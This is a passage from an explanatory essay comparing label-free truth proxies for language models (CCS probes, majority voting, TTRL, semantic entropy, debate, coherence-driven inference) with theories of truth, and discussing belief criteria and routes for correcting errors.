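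| Training confidence against known answers | Fit with recorded answers | Charles I died in 1648, if the answer key has that date | The record depends on the facts | Ground-truth labels |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among samples | Sydney, in ten different wordings | Wrong answers vary from sample to sample | A model's judgment of which answers mean the same |
| Consistency checks on forecasts | Fit with the rules of probability | One detailed false future, held with near certainty | Inaccurate forecasters also contradict themselves | The rules of probability |

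The last column leaves out the pretraining text, which all the methods draw on.

The falsehoods in the third column are all systematic. Errors that change from one sample or statement to the next usually lower the score because they break agreement or consistency, but errors that recur in the same form do not.

Suppose a model has learned the misconception that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A CCS probe can give this claim a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0. ICM can label the claim true along with related claims about untapped mental powers. If most sampled answers repeat the claim, majority voting will select it, TTRL will reward it, and semantic entropy will be low. In a debate, a judge who shares the misconception may side with the debater who defends it. Accepting only claims that several methods agree on would not remove this error, because the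 same training text can explain all of their agreement.

The conditions in the fourth column concern the model, the questions, the judge or the record. A user can calculate most of the methods' scores without labels, but the scores do not show whether these conditions hold. For example, a model's samples look the same whether or not its population majority is right.

### When coherence and voting disagree

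The proxies agree on errors like the one about the brain, but they can conflict even when they use the same probabilities. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It predicts the following combinations, with some very small probabilities omitted.

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
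| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Other with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

Coherence in their sense is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Mayonnaise with both foods scores log₂ 0.30, or −1.74, and every other possible pair scores log₂ 0.175, or −2.51, so coherence selects mayonnaise for both. A vote treats the two questions separately, and mayonnaise loses each one by 0.30 to 0.35. With enough samples, the vote returns a pair such as mustard on the burger and ketchup with the fries.

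Which result is better depends on the goal. If the model's probabilities are right, the answers in the mayonnaise pair are both right 30% of the time and both wrong 70% of the time. Mustard and ketchup are both right only 17.5% of the time, but exactly one of them is right another 35% of the time. The vote therefore gets 35% of answers right on average, compared with 30% for the coherent pair. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly, so voting is more accurate in their own example. Coherence would be better where one wrong answer makes the others useless, as in planning a train journey with a connection.

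Neither method establishes what a particular person eats. Someone may put mayonnaise on her burger and dip her fries in ketchup, a combination with zero probability in the table. Each method would then get at most one answer right.

Finding the most coherent pair is also a problem. Qiu and colleagues search for it by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one answer and draws a replacement for it, given the others. In this example, a search that starts from mustard and ketchup never reaches mayonnaise, because ketchup with the fries rules out mayonnaise on the burger. Likewise, a search that starts from mayonnaise never leaves it. If small probabilities replace the zeros, the search can move between the groups, but only rarely.

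### Whether debate is a search for coherence

Qiu and colleagues also describe debate as an exact instance of coherence optimization. In their version, a model answers two questions, why a claim is correct and why it is incorrect, and then keeps rewriting each argument in response to the other. They say that eventually, the more coherent a pair of arguments is, the more often it appears.

This does describe part of what happens in a debate. A case written without an opponent in mind may fail at the first objection, and revising it should produce a case that anticipates that objection.

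The proof has a gap that is easy to repair. In the published procedure, both sides revise at the same time, each replying to what the other wrote in the previous round. Two arguments from the same round are therefore not replies to each other, and in the long run they become statistically independent. In the sauce example, with tiny probabilities in place of the zeros, simultaneous revision would pair mayonnaise on the burger with ketchup on the fries about 10% of the time (0.30 × 0.35), although the model gives that pair almost no probability. The result holds if one pairs each argument with the reply to it.

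A more serious problem is that the formal version has no judge. It produces an argument for the claim and an argument against it, so even the most coherent pair does not show whether the claim is true. For example, two stock arguments about school homework may be highly probable together just because people often print them side by side.

It also leaves out the incentive to win. Each side writes a reply that is likely under the pretrained model, which on a familiar topic may be a talking point. A debater trained to win learns to say whatever will change the judge's mind, whether that is an obscure fact, like the two-week passport service in the dispute about Bali, or an invented quotation. Irving and colleagues hoped that this incentive would favour the truth, and much of the later research tests whether it does.

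The formal version better describes discussions in which several models revise their answers after reading one another's and no judge decides. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the proxy is still the judge's verdict.

### Using a sign and relying on it alone

One objection to linking these methods with theories of truth is that they use coherence or agreement only as evidence of truth. Burns and colleagues needed to assume only that truth has certain consistency properties, which other features may share. When TTRL produced nearly unanimous wrong answers on AIME 2025, researchers reported a failure. They would not have done so if they thought that truth was agreement.

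The designers' opinions have no effect on the score. A machine that sorts bottles by litmus colour alone will put red ink among the acids, however much its builder knows about chemistry. Similarly, the CCS loss has terms only for consistency and confidence, so these signs of truth take the place of truth itself, and no other evidence can outweigh them.

The objection seems right about methods whose output a person weighs against other evidence. A doctor who sees ten samples disagree about a dose can treat the disagreement only as a warning and look the dose up. But the reply seems right about training on a proxy alone, because training changes the model to raise the score, as if the litmus machine could also adjust the contents of the bottles.

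Even then, any tendency towards truth must come from outside the objective. In the main theorem of Qiu and colleagues, it comes from the pretrained model.

However, they do not always distinguish coherence, as a sign of truth, from truth itself. In discussing how to detect deception, they write that giving answers that are plausible together across many related questions "is equivalent to actually being truthful". This conflicts with their admission elsewhere that a search for coherence can end in a consistent falsehood.

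### Computing a coherence theory

Huntsman and Thomas (2025) openly adopt a coherence theory of truth in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, and conclude that it is now feasible to implement it on a computer. A language model reads a set of claims and records which pairs support each other and which conflict. A program then divides the claims into accepted and rejected ones. A division scores higher for each conflicting pair it separates and lower for each supporting pair it separates. To connect the result with the facts, they propose fixing well-established claims as true in advance, which they describe as anchoring the theory in correspondence.

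Their opening illustration, about Dutch cities, shows why an anchor is needed. It has nine claims, and all four top-scoring divisions group "The Hague is the capital" with the claims that parliament and the prime minister are there. The capital is Amsterdam, although parliament sits in The Hague. A division that gets both facts right scores slightly lower.

One anchor would not be enough in this example. Swapping the accepted and rejected sides doesn't change the score, much as reversing every answer a probe gives doesn't change the CCS loss. If the program had to accept "Amsterdam is the capital", it could keep any of the best divisions and accept the side containing that claim, but that side always contains "Parliament is in Amsterdam" too. The user would also have to specify where parliament sits, and would therefore be supplying much of the answer.

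Huntsman and Thomas tested whether models could identify the relations between claims, using artificial sets of 5 to 23 claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 when few of the claims were related and 0.69 when most were. The test did not measure whether the accepted claims were true.

Comparing claims in pairs also misses some contradictions. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give the example of "The earth is flat", "The earth has a blue sky" and "Flat planets have red skies". Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. They propose a mathematical framework for combining local comparisons into a check on the whole set, but have not built the full system.

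### Several theories in one model

In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) find traces of all four theories in InstructGPT, a 2022 model closely related to the first ChatGPT. They connect pretraining with consensus, since the model repeats what its training text says most often. Predicting the next word also involves coherence with what came before. Given the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, the model assigned a probability of 99.12% to "mortal" as the word completing the conclusion. The people who rated its answers applied a pragmatist standard when they favoured helpful ones, and correspondence when they relied on what they knew of the world, for example that objects fall downwards.

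Munn and colleagues conclude that the model does not fit any single theory of truth. We can still assign a theory to each objective, because developers can train one model on several objectives in turn. The consensus in pretraining is among the writers of the training text, while the consensus in a vote is among samples from one model.

Munn and colleagues had several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT complete "Two plus two equals" 100 times each. Larger models were more likely to give a wrong answer, in some cases a quarter of the time, apparently because George Orwell's novel *1984* made "two plus two equals five" famous. Training on human ratings removed the error from all but one model. Munn and colleagues suggest that "five" has a kind of literary truth, and conclude that truth depends on how people build and use a model. A simpler explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous. It can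 be read as a sum or as a line from the novel, and each reading has one right answer.

### Deflationism and labelled benchmarks

A deflationist would say that most of this dispute rests on a mistake, because truth has no nature for a proxy to capture. On this view, saying that a vote tracks the truth means only that it tends to return Canberra if Canberra is the capital, 18 if the answer to the sum is 18, and so on. The vote's success is then explained by facts about geography, arithmetic and training text, and the explanation may differ from one subject to another. This fits the finding that votes work better on competition mathematics, where wrong answers scatter, than on multiple-choice questions, where they often coincide.

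All the methods' accuracy figures come from comparing answers with labels, so researchers who leave labels out of training bring them back for testing. That is reasonable, but it limits the tests to questions that somebody can answer, while the methods are meant for questions that nobody can. A proxy may track the facts in school mathematics because most of what people write about the subject is right, but it may fail on a question that specialists have got wrong. The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues show that results can change sharply when the data are less convenient, even on questions with known answers.

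### Four requirements for a belief

One response to the weakness of any single sign is to require several at once. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do this for beliefs. They ask when something inside a model is enough like a belief for the word to be useful, and propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

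- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** It roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, survives rewording, and extends to compound claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** The model relies on it in producing its output.

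They argue that accuracy alone is too weak because researchers can test it only on settled claims, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not accept both answers. Coherence alone is also too weak, as they had already argued about CCS.

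The criterion of use requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher could alter the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that they mark it as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein note some evidence against uniformity. In one study, the direction that separated true from false statements differed between affirmative and negative sentences about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that better techniques may find a more complicated representation that still works across subjects.

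They also argue that the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people do not work on language models. One can pay a person according to the Brier score, but a model cannot receive the money and may not want it. Training with calibration rewards instead uses the Brier score to adjust the model's parameters, so it may teach the model to produce good estimates without revealing a belief it already had.

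A representation that met all four criteria could still be wrong about a particular claim. Herrmann and Levinstein even hope that it would help researchers find a model's systematic false beliefs. A perfect reading of a model's beliefs would show whether the model says what it believes, but someone would still have to check whether those beliefs are true.

### How a mistake gets corrected

That last step requires some route by which the facts can affect the answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares such routes without taking a position on what truth is. It analyzes what Reynolds calls an arrangement, which is the model together with any records, tools, sensors or reviewers it uses for a task. A model can inherit the effects of past corrections from its training text, or a live route can supply new evidence that affects its present answer.

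Suppose a country moves its capital a month after a model's training ends. Every answer sampled from the model may still name the old city, and a probe's outputs may be perfectly consistent with that answer. TTRL would keep changing the model, but only towards its own majority answer. A debate could correct the mistake if the judge or a debater had information about the move. A model trained on labelled answers would have no advantage over the others, because its labels affected it only during training. It might state 99% confidence in the old capital, and its calibration on earlier questions would not reveal the error.

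Reynolds lists five conditions for correcting a new mistake. The relevant change has to reach the arrangement, and the arrangement has to be able to register that something is wrong. The check must not repeat the original error. The discrepancy has to be specific enough to guide a response, and the response has to improve the answer in time. A thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports drift meets the first four conditions, but it fails the fifth if everyone ignores the alerts.

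This suggests which remedy should help with which task. Self-consistency should help most when an answer lacks internal coherence. Looking up documents should help with questions that records can answer, and running code should help most when the model revises its work after a failed test. Human ratings should improve conversation before they improve accuracy, unless the raters check the facts.

Reynolds proposes a medical experiment to test the distinction between routes. One set of questions would ask for recommendations found in guidelines, and the answers to the other set would depend on a patient's current measurements. Access to documents should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If documents alone helped equally with both, the result would count against the distinction.

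He has not yet tested the predictions on real systems. He concedes that a simpler theory predicts the same result in the medical experiment, since documents and measurements supply different information. The harder test is whether his five conditions predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a list of the available information does.

A second proposed experiment would test the effect of independence by comparing two checkers that are equally accurate and have the same information, one related to the model that wrote the answers and one trained separately. Reynolds predicts that the checker that repeats fewer of the model's errors will correct more of them. The experiment would have to measure directly how many errors each checker shares with the model, since models from different developers can share many mistakes.
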